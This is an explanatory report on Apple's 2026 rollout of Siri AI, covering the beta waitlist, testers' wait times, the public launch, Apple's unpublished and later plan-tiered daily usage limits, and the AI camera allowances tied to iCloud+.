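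Apple's AI could be expensive to run despite the company's low capital expenditure. Server rent is recorded as a running cost, and Apple's strongest model runs in Google's data centres. Cook told Mohan that Apple's AI spending appeared in its operating expenses and in other parts of its accounts. Research and development, one of those operating expenses, reached $34.0 billion in the first nine months of Apple's financial year, almost as much as in the whole of the previous year. That total also includes ordinary product development, so it does not show how much Apple spent on AI.

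In reply to another analyst, Cook called the ability to handle some requests on the device "sort of a competitive weapon". A paid allowance makes sense for the requests that still reach a server, since the people who use the most capacity would help pay for it.

### The value of upgrades to the services business

iCloud+ upgrades would also help Apple grow. Its services business, which includes iCloud+, the App Store and Apple TV, has more than 1.5 billion paid subscriptions. In the June quarter, the business kept 75.6 per cent of its revenue after direct costs, compared with 40.1 per cent for devices. But services revenue was 2.1 per cent lower than analysts expected. Kevan Parekh attributed the slower growth mainly to exchange rates and mentioned weaker mobile gaming.

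Evercore ISI analyst Amit Daryanani had already called the usage limits a potential "monetization lever", according to MacRumors' *iCloud+ Is Starting to Look Like Apple's Paid AI Tier*. He suggested that Apple could later add more AI features to iCloud+ or to Apple One, its subscription bundle.

The effect on Apple's total income would probably be small at first. If 10 million subscribers moved from the 200 GB plan to the 2 TB plan at US prices, Apple would take in another $70 million a month, or $210 million a quarter, which is about 0.7 per cent of services revenue. The money would matter more relative to the cost of running Siri AI, which Apple has not disclosed.

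That cost depended partly on how many countries Siri AI would reach. Cook said on the call that China had approved the original Apple Intelligence features the week before, but that Siri AI would need more work there.

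## June to November 2026: the opt-in and the waitlist

From June until early November 2026, people who met the device, language and region requirements still had to request Siri AI and wait for Apple to approve them. Testers reported waits from under an hour to about two weeks. Apple kept the waitlist when it released iOS 27 to the public on 14 September. It also released Siri AI as a "beta", a label for usable software that its maker considers unfinished.

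In early November, Apple stopped requiring everyone to join the waitlist, though it said the waitlist could return when demand was high. Users still had to turn on Siri AI, and Apple still called it a beta.

### Earlier beta labels and the 2024 waitlist

Apple introduced the original Siri as a beta in 2011 and kept the label for two years, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026). Anyone who bought an iPhone 4S, the phone it launched on, could use it immediately, without a waitlist.

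Apple combined a beta label with a waitlist in October 2024, when it released the first Apple Intelligence features in iOS 18.1. Owners of compatible iPhones had to request access in Settings, and Apple notified them after granting it. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence has a waitlist in iOS 18.1, here's why* quotes a warning from Apple's support pages that the results "may be inaccurate, unexpected, or offensive". The article argues that Apple could collect feedback, limit the harm from mistakes and avoid overloading its servers by letting people in gradually. Apple's warning covers only the mistakes, and 9to5Mac itself connected them to the waitlist.

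Each phone had to download the on-device models separately from iOS 18.1, and some features also contacted Private Cloud Compute every time someone used them. A waitlist could therefore make sense even for models that run on the phone, though one reader objected that a phone either has them or doesn't.

Developers waiting for Siri AI in June 2026 remembered waiting only about two hours for Apple Intelligence during testing in 2024.

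Shortly before the June 2026 announcement, Mark Gurman reported that Apple was internally calling the new Siri a "beta" and a "preview". MacRumors relayed Gurman's view that Apple might therefore use a waitlist again in September, at least for certain features. The waitlist covered the whole assistant and began with the first test version.

### Joining the waitlist in the first beta

Apple released the first iOS 27 beta to developers on 8 June, shortly after its keynote. The beta covered the whole operating system, which Apple tests every summer before the September release. iDrop News noted that nearly everything Apple had demonstrated was already working in it, whereas Apple Intelligence had arrived in stages. However, installing the beta did not switch on Siri AI.

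To request access to Siri AI, a tester opened the new Siri menu in Settings, tapped "Join Waitlist" and followed the prompts (Christoffel, 2026, *iOS 27 beta has a waitlist for accessing new Siri AI*). iGeeksBlog lists an extra step before joining, in which the tester chose "Try New Siri" and a banner opened reading "Siri with Apple Intelligence (Beta)". Settings then showed that the tester had joined the waitlist, but not their place in the queue or an expected date.

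In the meantime, the phone kept the older Siri. BGR told people who installed the public beta in July that pressing the side button still brought up the old interface, with its glowing border around the screen. They also did not have the separate Siri app yet. iPhone in Canada's *Downloaded the iOS 27 Beta?* (2026) described the main AI features as greyed out and said early users were posting screenshots of their queue status on social media.

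Once Apple approved a tester's request, the phone downloaded several gigabytes of AI models in the background, and Siri AI became available when the download finished. In the Apple developer forum thread *iPhone 16 Pro failing to install new Siri Beta*, one person complained that the Siri update had been stuck for a long time despite a Wi-Fi connection. A member of Apple's developer relations staff advised installing any newer beta first.

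Apple seems to have run the waitlist by device. It promised to notify testers when the new Siri was available "for your iPhone", and one developer reported joining separately on an iPhone, a MacBook Air and two iPads. iGeeksBlog, however, describes Apple approving the user's account. If approval was by device, someone with several devices could have had the new Siri on one and the old Siri on another.

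The first round of testing did not include the Apple Watch. Apple planned to add Siri AI to it in a later beta, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026).

### How long testers waited

MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* suggested on 8 June that the first developers to install the update might wait only hours. PhoneArena's *Don't expect instant access to Siri AI when stable iOS 27 drops* (2026) reports that its writer got access in less than an hour but knew of others who waited a couple of weeks.

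Many complaints about longer waits appeared on Apple's developer forum, especially in the thread *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist*. News sites also summarized testers' experiences, including in Lovejoy's *Prepare to wait for Siri AI access when iOS 27 launches*, MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches*, and Gizmodo's guide to the July public beta. Their estimates differ considerably.

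| Who reported it | Wait |
|---|---|
| PhoneArena's writer | Less than an hour |
| A forum user who joined about 90 minutes after the keynote | Around 48 hours |
| BGR's writer, who installed the beta a week after its release | Up to 72 hours |
| Forum users who were still waiting | 9, 11 and 12 days |
| MacRumors, summing up the test period | Up to a week for some people |
| Lovejoy, summing up the test period | One to two weeks for many people |
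| Gizmodo, going by posts on Reddit | Almost two weeks |

The individual reports and the summaries are compatible if most of the long waits came from people who missed the first round of approvals, but they do not give an average wait. People who got in within ten minutes had little reason to post in a thread about delays, so the forum over-represents people who waited a long time. On the other hand, someone who wrote "12 and counting" was still waiting, so their full wait was longer than the figure they posted.

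Some of the posts are also unreliable. One user in the thread *Siri waitlist* complained of waiting for more than a week, then in the next sentence gave the wait as 48 hours. Another, in the longer thread, claimed to have joined at 3.30 pm Eastern time, which they described as half an hour into the keynote, but the keynote had started at 1 pm. These errors have little effect on the general finding that waits varied from minutes to well over a week, but they make it much harder to work out the order in which Apple let people in.

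### Who got in first

Testers had several theories about the order in which people got access. The simplest was first come, first served. The user who posted the accepted answer in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* assumed this, and had joined on the first day and waited about two days. But another user in the same thread had been waiting for more than 48 hours, while a friend got access within an hour of joining. The developer who started the thread *Siri AI* had also heard of people who joined later and got in sooner.

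BGR's writer installed the beta a week late and still had Siri AI within 72 hours, which also fits poorly with that theory. If other people really waited 12 days from the start of testing, Apple was not admitting everyone strictly in the order they signed up. The 12-day group might have joined later than they seem to have, or had a language or region setting that disqualified them. The posts rarely give enough detail to check.

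Approval in waves fits the reports better. The first post in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* mentions an initial wave in the hours after the keynote, and BGR reports that most people who got in quickly had installed the beta within its first 30 minutes. Apple may have opened a certain number of places, filled them that afternoon and then admitted more groups over the following days. It could also have picked people at random within each group, which would look much the same to outsiders.

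*Siri AI* suggests that newer devices may have had priority, because an iPhone 15 Pro and an iPad with an M1 chip were still waiting after other people had got access. But owners of the iPhone 17 Pro Max, then one of Apple's newest phones, also complained about the wait. People in Canada and the UK wondered whether they were waiting because of their country. No one supported either explanation with more than a handful of cases.

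Many testers blamed the wait on indexing, the building of the Spotlight catalogue that Siri searches. Indexing can take days after a major update. Since the new Siri needs the catalogue, testers had reason to think Apple approved a phone only after indexing finished. But one user who had received access wrote that indexing was "not related". If that phone was still indexing, as the post implies, Apple did not require a finished index.

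A later post in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* seems to suggest the opposite. After the poster installed the second beta, the indexing problem disappeared, the phone ran cooler and Apple approved the request. But Apple might have approved it around then anyway, and thousands of people would have been installing the same update that week. Settling the question would require the joining and approval times for a random sample of testers, along with their devices and countries. Apple has those records but has not published them.

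### The waiting-time messages in the seventh beta

In late August, MacRumors forum member pdfu found new waitlist code in the seventh betas of iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27. According to MacRumors, the code lets Apple tell people on the waitlist how long they are likely to wait. The device fetches the message from an Apple server and displays it, so Apple can change the text as demand and capacity change, without releasing a software update.

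The messages are specific to each user, so two people could see different estimates on the same day. When pdfu checked, however, the server was sending only a general message that the user would be notified once the new Siri was available for their device. macOS includes nearly the same sentence as a fallback in case the server does not respond.

MacRumors and 9to5Mac both took the discovery as a sign that the queue would continue after the public release. This was a sensible inference from the code, since Apple had little reason to add waiting-time messages in the last weeks of testing if the waitlist was about to end. However, eWeek's *Apple's AI-Powered Siri Could Launch With a Waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) noted on 26 August that Apple had not confirmed it.

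The code also provides less information about the queue than some coverage suggested. Apple had been able to admit people remotely since June, when testers gained access without installing anything new. The seventh beta only let Apple tell people what to expect, which did not get them in faster. The presence of the code also does not show that the public ever saw a specific estimate.

Some beta testers were annoyed that they might have to join the waitlist again. In the comments under the MacRumors article, pdfu told them that anyone who already had Siri AI would not need to rejoin.

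### The public launch

On 9 September, Apple confirmed that Siri AI would still be in beta when the finished operating systems came out, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026). In its release notes for iOS 27, reprinted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*, Apple promised a more capable Siri that "is rolling out to users". Many readers could easily have missed that everyone with a compatible phone would be able to get the operating system on the same day, but not the new Siri.

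Apple (2026) released the updates on 14 September. That day, AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) told readers they would have to join the waitlist before Apple gave them access. TechRadar's *Got iOS 27 but can't find the new Siri?* warned people who had updated their phones for the new assistant that they would be disappointed.

After the update, iOS 27 asked users whether to enable Siri AI. Those who declined could turn it on later in the Siri section of Settings by choosing to try the new version. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* said that users might get access immediately or be put on the waitlist, but Vegvari says that everyone who tried to enable it went on the list automatically. Both accounts could be accurate, because a request that Apple approved within a minute or two would have seemed immediate.

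Engadget's guide relied on beta testers for the length of the wait, and they had reported anything from a few minutes to a few days. Their reports were a weak basis for predicting the public queue. eWeek had cautioned in August that a test group of mostly developers and enthusiasts is very different from millions of customers updating their phones at roughly the same time. Apple had also had three months to prepare. It did not announce how many people were on the list.

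The waitlist was still in place a week after the release. On 21 September, Wankhede (2026) wrote in Engadget's *Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?* that the waitlist was slowing Apple's rollout of the assistant and that readers might have to wait a bit longer to use it properly.

#### The opt-in, the label and the queue

Coverage of the launch often ran together three separate conditions.

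| | What it meant at launch | After early November |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Siri AI stayed off until the user asked for it | Still required |
| Beta label | Apple described Siri AI as unfinished | Still in place |
| Waitlist | Apple had to approve the request before the download began | Only when demand is high |

Users who were happy with the older Siri could ignore the invitation to opt in, and their phones would not download several gigabytes of models for Siri AI. Opting in did not guarantee access, because Apple controlled the waitlist.

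The beta label warned users to expect faults but did not restrict access. The public could get Siri AI in the ordinary release of iOS 27, without joining Apple's testing programme or installing test software. Gizmodo put "beta" in quotation marks when it announced the release date, perhaps because Apple was releasing the assistant to the general public and had made it the main attraction of the update.

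Apple used the beta label without a waitlist for the original Siri in 2011, and an opt-in can exist without a beta label or a waitlist. Many people saw all three on the same screen in September, which made them look like one restriction.

### Why Apple used a waitlist

Apple said little about its reasons for the waitlist. When eWeek examined the matter in late August, the company had not said that a shortage of computing capacity was the cause, and a waitlist alone does not prove there was a shortage. Most of the explanations came from journalists and users.

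#### Server capacity

Lovejoy thought Apple had "likely" used the beta waitlist to measure how much people used Siri AI and estimate how much server capacity it would need. Lovejoy's reasoning is sound, but PhoneArena repeated the claim as something Apple had "reportedly" done, without giving a source, so the two articles should not count as independent evidence.

Suppose, hypothetically, that Apple admits a million people and its servers receive 20,000 requests a minute at the busiest time of day. Apple can then expect about 200,000 a minute from ten million similar users, and check that its servers can handle that many before admitting the next group. The first users are probably keener than average, so the estimate would tend to be too high, which is safer than too low. Without a queue, Apple would learn the real figure on launch evening, when everyone was trying the new Siri at once.

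A daily limit on each device would not solve that problem, because ten million people who each send five requests in the same hour could overload the servers without anyone reaching the limit. Apple could use the waitlist to control how many people had access and the daily limits to control how much each person used.

Download size may also have been part of the reason for the waitlist. In the MacRumors comments, pdfu wrote that the waitlist helped Apple manage more than 10 GB of model data for each device, in addition to the traffic to Private Cloud Compute. The figure is plausible given Apple's storage maximums of 8 GB or 14 GB, depending on the device. If ten million devices downloaded 10 GB each in one day, Apple would have to deliver more than 1,100 GB per second.

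Still, Apple distributes operating systems every September without a waitlist, and those are also several gigabytes, so it has the equipment for large downloads. Computing answers for millions of people is a newer and more expensive task.

#### Staged testing

Apple may also have wanted to find faults in Siri AI while relatively few people had it. An assistant that reads private messages and acts inside apps can do more damage than one that sets timers, and testers cannot anticipate everything the public will ask of it. If Siri AI had sent texts to the wrong people, Apple could have stopped admitting users while it fixed the problem.

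Siri AI still had faults shortly before its release. PhoneArena found it greatly improved by the seventh beta, but it sometimes interrupted or misheard long spoken requests. In June, iPhone in Canada had named stability and infrastructure as the two reasons for the waitlist.

Concern about quality may have made Apple more cautious at the start, but it cannot have been a sufficient reason for a waitlist by the end. By November, Apple had removed the waitlist and was willing to give Siri AI to every eligible person who asked, even though it still labeled the product a beta.

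#### Caution after the delays

Apple had advertised a more personal Siri in 2024 and then missed its release dates. iDrop News argued in June that the company was unlikely to let itself fail so publicly again. Admitting people slowly would reduce the risk of a bad launch day, and calling the product a beta would lower expectations.

Apple had already used a waitlist and a beta label for Apple Intelligence in October 2024, five months before it admitted that the personal Siri features would be late. The delays may have made Apple more careful about how fast it let people in, but the waitlist and beta label look more like its usual way of introducing AI features.

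Limited capacity is the most convincing explanation for the waitlist. In November, Apple said the waitlist could return if demand was high, and did not mention accuracy or further testing. Apple had also added five languages in late October, which made many more people eligible, and dropped the general queue less than two weeks later. It is unlikely to have done both if it was struggling to serve its English-speaking users. By then Apple had seen several weeks of real use and probably knew how much traffic to expect.

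Demand could still refer to downloads as well as to requests, and Apple has not released figures for either.

### The end of the mandatory waitlist

Apple removed the general waitlist without announcing it. 9to5Mac reported the change on 4 November, about seven weeks after the public release, and other sites followed on 6 November. Apple had updated a support document to say that Siri AI would begin downloading as soon as a user activated it. *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI* (Chawake, 2026) described this as the end of the mandatory waitlist.

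AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026) reports that the waitlist is mostly gone, but under the revised document Apple can still use one during periods of high demand, and the length of the wait may vary. Apple did not define high demand. Presumably it could be caused by a new iPhone, support for more languages, or Christmas morning, when many people set up new devices.

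AppleInsider tried the new process on the morning of Friday 6 November and got access immediately. This was only one test, nearly two months after the launch, but it matched what Apple had written.

Users still had to opt in. According to Vegvari, they opened Settings on a compatible phone, selected Siri and tapped "Try Siri AI (Beta)", then chose a voice, enrolled and reviewed their privacy settings. The button's name shows that Apple still labelled the feature a beta. Someone who had never responded to the September invitation would still have had the older Siri in November, even with an eligible phone and no waitlist.

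Even with "instant access", users had to wait for the phone to download the models before the assistant worked. The download was several gigabytes, which can take hours on a slow connection.

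## September and October 2026: what limits applied when iOS 27 shipped

When Apple began admitting the public to Siri AI on 14 September, it had not published a figure for how much anyone could use it. A support document from five days earlier referred to usage limits "in the future", but other Apple texts from the same day described daily limits as if they already existed. Apple gave exact numbers only for its restriction on AI features for home security cameras, which required at least the 2 TB iCloud+ plan.

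On 2 November Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, still described limits as something to come. Most people who used Siri AI in September and October probably never hit a limit, although Apple may have enforced a high one without announcing it.

### The first support document

Apple published *Learn about Apple Intelligence usage limits* on 9 September, the day of its autumn product event. The document names five groups of features that rely on server models:

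- Siri AI
- Image Playground
- three photo-editing tools, called Spatial Reframing, Extend and Clean Up
- Shortcuts, when it uses AFM 3 Cloud or AFM 3 Cloud Pro
- other companies' apps that use Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute

Apple says the list is incomplete. The list includes Siri AI as a whole, even though the phone does part of Siri's work. Apple did not distinguish everyday requests from advanced ones until November, so in September users could not tell whether setting a timer would count toward the limits. One MacRumors reader imagined Siri demanding payment for directions home.

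According to the document, users get "enhanced access" to these features from the "2027 software releases", meaning iOS 27 and its companion systems, which came out in 2026. Apple does not promise unlimited use or explain what the access is enhanced relative to. The phrase could mean more access than iOS 26 offered, or more than users will have once limits begin. The second meaning fits better, because Apple discusses future limits immediately after listing the features.

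In the next and most important clause, Apple says that in the future it "will implement usage limits on these and other" features to keep the service reliable for everyone. The clause gives no date or number, as 9to5Mac's *Apple shares more details about Apple Intelligence usage limits and terms* pointed out that day.

A person who reaches a limit in one feature can use it again after "a time out period". Apple does not say how long this lasts, and the document does not use the word "daily", so it could be an hour or until the next morning. The limits apply to particular features, so someone who had made too many pictures in Image Playground could presumably still talk to Siri.

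Limits may vary with the feature, the complexity of the request, system demand, system policies and "other factors". Apple could therefore count a request that needs several steps more heavily than a simple question, or allow less use on a busy evening than in the middle of the night. The last two factors are so broad that Apple could set almost any limit.

Finally, Apple says increased access "will be available for a fee". In June it had tied increased access to iCloud+, but this document mentions iCloud+ only in connection with cameras. It was therefore still unclear whether Apple would sell extra AI use as a separate add-on, as Lovejoy had worried in July it might.

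### What the usage terms added

On the same day, Apple published the Apple Intelligence Usage Terms, which people accept by using the features. The terms allow Apple to change which features have limits and how large those limits are at any time. A feature that reaches its limit may stop working or keep working with reduced functions until the limit resets. The support document mentions only the first outcome.

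The terms also let Apple slow down, suspend or further limit "unreasonable use" without a further announcement. This includes excessive, abusive, fraudulent and automated use. Apple may consider how much and how often someone uses a feature, how complex the requests are, how busy the system is, and the pattern of use, but it gives no threshold for any of these. The inclusion of automated use is awkward because Shortcuts is designed for automation.

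From the first day, Apple had the right to slow down a very heavy user, whether or not it had set a standard allowance. It can also impose limits without notice or liability, and people who keep using the features after the terms change accept the new terms. The terms do not promise paying customers any particular amount of use.

### Whether a limit was already in force

Apple described the daily usage limits differently in June and September. MacTrast's *iCloud+ Subscribers to Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits* quotes Apple's June announcement that some features, including image generation, "have daily usage limits". On 9 September, Apple (2026) stated in a footnote to a press release about its health features that Siri AI, photo editing, Image Playground and the models in Shortcuts "are subject to daily usage limits". The same footnote sets a minimum age of 13 for Siri AI.

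The footnote applies the phrase "in the future" to paid access, which suggests that the limits exist now and the option to pay comes later. The support document applies the phrase to the limits themselves, which is inconsistent with its opening sentence, where some features already "have usage limits".

| Apple text | Wording on limits | Timing it implies |
|---|---|---|
| June press release | "have daily usage limits" | Already exist |
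| Support document, opening | "have usage limits" | Already exist |
| Support document, main clause | "will implement usage limits" | Later |
| Health press release | "are subject to daily usage limits" | Already exist |
| Usage terms | "may be subject to usage limits" | Not specified |

In its iOS 27 release notes, which iClarified (2026) reprinted, Apple was as noncommittal as in the usage terms, writing only that limits "may apply" to some features. It used the same words on its product page about writing with Siri.

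Apple lists Image Playground among the features for which it "will implement" limits, and the health press release uses the present tense for Siri AI too. The texts are therefore hard to reconcile by supposing that image generation had a limit from June and that Siri AI would get one later.

A footnote from another press release of 9 September makes the present tense less convincing as evidence. When it introduced the Apple Watch Series 12, Apple (2026) wrote that Live Rewind, which shows the last 15 seconds of a conversation as text, and Siri Recap, which summarises conversations, "are subject to daily usage limits". Neither feature had been released, and Apple planned to offer both as betas later in the year. Apple evidently uses this sentence to describe a feature's conditions, whether or not the feature is available yet. The June announcement also concerned software that the public did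 not yet have.

Most September headlines were accurate but easy to misread. iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) used the future tense, as did MacRumors in its opening sentence. Apple World Today's *There will be a daily usage limit for Siri AI* (2026) opened by announcing a daily limit for Siri AI, "coming on Monday with iOS 27". The quoted phrase referred to Siri AI, but a hurried reader could easily have thought the limit was coming on Monday too. Apple had confirmed that Siri AI would be among the limited features.

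On the wording alone, the better reading is that Apple reserved a right to limit use later. Of these texts, only the support document is devoted to usage limits, and its main clause is the only statement about when they would begin. Apple's November revision, as quoted by Viticci, also fits this reading because it ties increased access to the 27.3 release.

This reading does not rule out an unannounced limit. Chawake (2026), in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%*, relays a leak that put the earlier free allowance at 320 requests a day per device. AppleInsider's *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (2026) also describes the change in iOS 27.3 as a cut to an existing allowance. If the leaked figure is right and applied from September, a user would have had to send a request every three minutes for 16 hours to reach it. Such a limit would protect the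 servers from runaway automations, but few people would notice it.

### The lack of complaints

No user seems to have publicly reported reaching a Siri AI limit between the release on 14 September and the middle of November. A low daily limit would almost certainly have drawn complaints within days, because Apple's customers had filled forum threads with complaints about the waitlist, and MacRumors readers had objected to the planned fee before Apple named a price.

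The lack of user reports about reaching a limit could mean that there was no limit or that it was too high for ordinary users to reach. Apple also did not say in September whether users would see a notice when they reached a limit. A few people may have reached one and mistaken it for a bug in the beta software.

Reviewers' experience is consistent with this. By 3 November, TechRadar had tested the assistant across Apple's devices, and its article *Apple just confirmed Siri AI will have usage limits* called it "remarkably good". The article treated limits as something that might arrive soon and did not mention reaching one.

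An early complaint about the daily limit appeared on 19 November in *Meglepően szigorú Siri AI napi használati korlátok* (2026), a post on the small Hungarian blog iTouch.hu. The writer reports quickly using up the allowance despite paying for extra storage. The post is weak evidence even about iOS 27.3, the beta it concerns, because the writer blames simple commands such as sending a message, which Apple exempts from the limit. It also does not show that a limit affected anyone in September or October, since the public had an earlier version.

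### AI features for home cameras

Apple was much more specific about security cameras. The Home app controls household devices such as lights, locks and cameras. In iOS 27, it can also write descriptions of recorded video clips, let users search them, and pick out noteworthy ones. MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for 2TB+ of iCloud Storage* reported in July that these features required an iPhone 15 Pro or later and a paid iCloud+ plan of at least 2 TB.

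Apple added the number of cameras for each plan to its September support document. The last column below shows each plan's US price divided by that number.

| iCloud+ plan | US price per month | Cameras with AI features | Price per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB or 200 GB | $0.99 or $2.99 | None | Not available |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | 1 | $9.99 |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 2 | $15.00 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 5 | $12.00 |

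These limits are separate from the older camera allowances, which apply to recording. A family with six cameras can record from all of them on the 2 TB plan, but the Home app will describe clips from only one. Adding a second camera to the AI features requires the 6 TB plan, which costs another $20 a month, and no plan extends those features to all six cameras.

People who already paid for 2 TB of storage got the first camera at no extra cost. Someone on the 200 GB plan would pay $7 more a month for the same camera and would also get 1.8 TB of storage they might not need.

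The allowances seem to have been larger during testing. MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for Enough iCloud Storage* reports that the fifth developer beta offered Stephen Robles video summaries for up to 15 cameras. He had 8 TB of storage, from a 6 TB plan and a 2 TB bundle. A reader with 2 TB from Apple One commented that the same beta would cover 5 of almost a dozen cameras. In September, the 2 TB plan covered only one. The beta may have allowed 5 cameras for 2 TB and 10 for 6 TB, which would explain Robles' total of 15 and make the September limits a fifth of those in the beta. That is a guess based on two accounts, one of them an anonymous comment.

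Apple was entitled to change the numbers before release, and it warns that supported camera counts "may change over time". Published numbers are useful because anyone can see that the 2 TB plan allows one camera, and would notice if Apple changed that limit again.

### John Ternus on limits and paid access

Ternus held his first earnings call as chief executive on 2 November. Apple had just reported revenue of $114.5 billion, a record for the September quarter. Quintet (2026) published his remarks the next day in *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use*.

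Ternus said there were "going to be some usage limits" on features that rely on server models, including Siri AI and photo editing. He said anyone who needed more capacity would be able to buy expanded access "in the future". He linked this to iCloud+, which he said had started out "largely about storage" and had since gained other features.

Tim Cook had told analysts in July that heavy users could move up to a larger iCloud+ plan, but that Apple had not yet worked out all the details. Ternus was firmer, saying that limits would come and that users could pay for access beyond them. But he was no clearer than Cook about what users would be buying. Quintet observed that "expanded access" could mean a different allowance with each iCloud+ plan, a top-up pack or an entirely new plan. Ternus gave no price, free allowance or starting date.

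His use of the future tense is good evidence that customers were not yet running into limits in the first seven weeks. If they had been, a chief executive would have had little reason to tell investors that limits were coming. He may have been repeating Apple's standard wording, but Apple had several wordings, and he chose the one that placed the limits later.

Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, said on the same call that it was too early to be sure how Siri AI requests would divide between the device and Private Cloud Compute. Apple counts the server costs as expenses of its services business, which also sells iCloud+ and would collect any fee. As more people use Siri AI for free, those costs reduce that business's profit.

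The call took place two days before 9to5Mac reported that Apple had dropped the general waitlist. Apple was making it easier to start using Siri AI while preparing to restrict how much each person could use it. This makes sense, because without the waitlist to control the number of users, Apple had more need to limit individual use.

### The argument over unpublished limits

Apple did not say how large the limits were, which made it hard for customers to plan. TechRadar warned that a usage limit could seriously reduce the assistant's value, especially for people who wanted to make Siri their main source of AI answers. Those people need to know whether it will still work in the evening. Someone who builds an hourly automation in Shortcuts needs to know whether it will run all day, and an app developer who relies on Apple's models needs to know how often customers can use them.

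In its report on Robles' cameras, MacRumors had expected Apple to list the limits for each iCloud+ plan by the time iOS 27 left testing, but Apple did not. In September, customers choosing between the $2.99 and $9.99 plans still could not tell whether the larger one allowed more use of Siri AI, or how Apple's offer compared with other AI companies' paid plans.

Because Apple did not publish the limit, it could lower it without anyone noticing. If Apple did allow 320 requests a day at first, customers had no official figure to compare with a smaller one later. Withholding the numbers also encourages suspicion. One MacRumors reader predicted that Apple would make the free version "just annoying enough" to push people into paying, and Apple could not easily show that this was wrong without publishing its limits.

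The best practical reason for not publishing a fixed number of requests is that some need more computing than others. IT之家's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026) reports that, in tests of a later beta, one Siri AI question could require two or three trips to the server. Looking for nearby bookshops that were open took two. A promise of 50 requests a day would therefore mean very different amounts of computing for different people. Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) adds that a user's allowance may run out faster than the number of questions suggests.

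The capacity available per user also varies. If Apple guarantees the same allowance every day, it has to choose one that its servers can support on the busiest day of the year. A flexible limit lets it allow more requests on other days. Suppose Apple's servers could handle 40 requests per user on Christmas Day and 100 on an ordinary Tuesday. A fixed limit of 40 would leave more than half of Tuesday's capacity unused.

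Apple also had little experience to go on. Lovejoy thought Apple had used the beta waitlist to estimate demand, and in November Parekh was still uncertain about how work was divided between phones and servers. A number published in September would have been partly a guess. If it had proved too high, Apple would have had to lower it for customers who might have bought a phone or a storage plan because of it.

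These are good reasons not to promise one exact limit, but they do not justify giving no figures. Apple could have published a guaranteed minimum and allowed more when capacity was available. It could also have shown each user a running total in Settings, or shown how much common requests would use.

The camera allowances weaken the argument about varying costs. A camera facing a busy street records far more clips than one in a quiet back garden, so the number of cameras is only a rough measure of server use. Apple published the allowances anyway, and customers could use them to choose a plan.

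## November and December 2026: iOS 27.3 ties daily limits to iCloud+ plans

On 16 November 2026, Apple released the second beta of iOS 27.3 and rewrote its support page on usage limits. Under the new scheme, each device gets a free daily allowance for features that run on servers. Customers with 200 GB or more of iCloud+ storage get up to 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as much, depending on their plan. Apple calls the free allowance for Siri AI "generous" but has not published its size.

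The developer pdfu, who had found the waiting-time messages in an August beta, found figures in the new beta that put the free allowance at 20 units a day. One question can use two or more units. In early December several sites reported that the allowance had previously been 320. Apple has confirmed neither number, and iOS 27.3 was still in testing on 2 December.

### The plans and their multipliers

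Apple calls the free allowance the standard device limit. The table below follows the one on Apple's support page, which Hackett reproduces.

| Plan | Siri AI and other server features | AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Standard device limit | Not available |
| 50 GB | Standard device limit | Not available |
| 200 GB | Up to 2 times the limit | Available |
| 2 TB | Up to 5 times the limit | Up to 5 times the access |
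| 6 TB | Up to 10 times the limit | Up to 10 times the access |
| 12 TB | Up to 20 times the limit | Up to 20 times the access |

In June Apple promised more access with "most" iCloud+ plans, and four of the five include it. The table also shows that subscribers don't have to buy a separate AI add-on, as Lovejoy worried in July that they might. The extra access comes with the storage plan at its current price, and Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) notes that Apple has announced no plan sold only for Siri AI. People who already pay for 200 GB or more get the larger allowance automatically.

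Apple divides the limited features into four categories: Siri AI, images, Shortcuts, and other companies' apps that use Apple's server models. Each device has a separate allowance for each category, so someone who has used up the image allowance can still use Siri AI. Image Playground and the photo-editing tools share the image allowance, which means that removing a person from a photo with Clean Up counts toward the same limit as generating a new picture.

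The rule for AFM Cloud Pro, Apple's strongest server model, is stricter. For the other features, a paid plan increases an allowance that everyone has, but people on the free and 50 GB plans cannot use Cloud Pro in Shortcuts at all. They can still build automations with the standard server model, AFM Cloud. In September, Apple had listed both models among the features with "enhanced access" without tying either to a plan, so free users appear to lose access to Cloud Pro in Shortcuts. The restriction covers only Shortcuts, and Apple does not say that Siri AI will stop using Cloud Pro for free users.

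Apple also leaves the size of the Cloud Pro allowance unclear. "Up to 5× Access" presumably means five times what the 200 GB plan provides, since the smaller plans provide none. If so, moving from 200 GB to 2 TB multiplies Cloud Pro use by five but Siri AI use by only two and a half.

### Everyday and advanced requests

Only requests Apple calls advanced, such as the one about Annika's party, count towards the Siri AI limit. Viticci quotes another example from Apple's page: "Add a summary of my San Francisco trip note to this email draft." Siri has to find the note, summarize it and add the summary to a different app. Everyday requests, such as creating calendar events, remain free and unlimited.

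MacDailyNews' *Apple’s iOS 27.3 beta adds daily usage limits for Siri AI* (2026) gives a fuller list of what makes a request advanced:

- it uses information from more than one app
- it asks for several distinct things
- it asks for a summary of content such as photos or attachments
- it changes many emails, notes or photos at once
- it asks Siri to create new content

By these criteria, archiving one email would probably be an everyday request, and archiving every newsletter from October would be an advanced one. "Which bookshop near me is open?" is a single short question that involves no private messages and changes nothing on the phone, yet pdfu found that it counts against the allowance. Apple may treat any answer that a server model writes as new content. Users therefore cannot tell from a question's length or apparent simplicity whether it will count.

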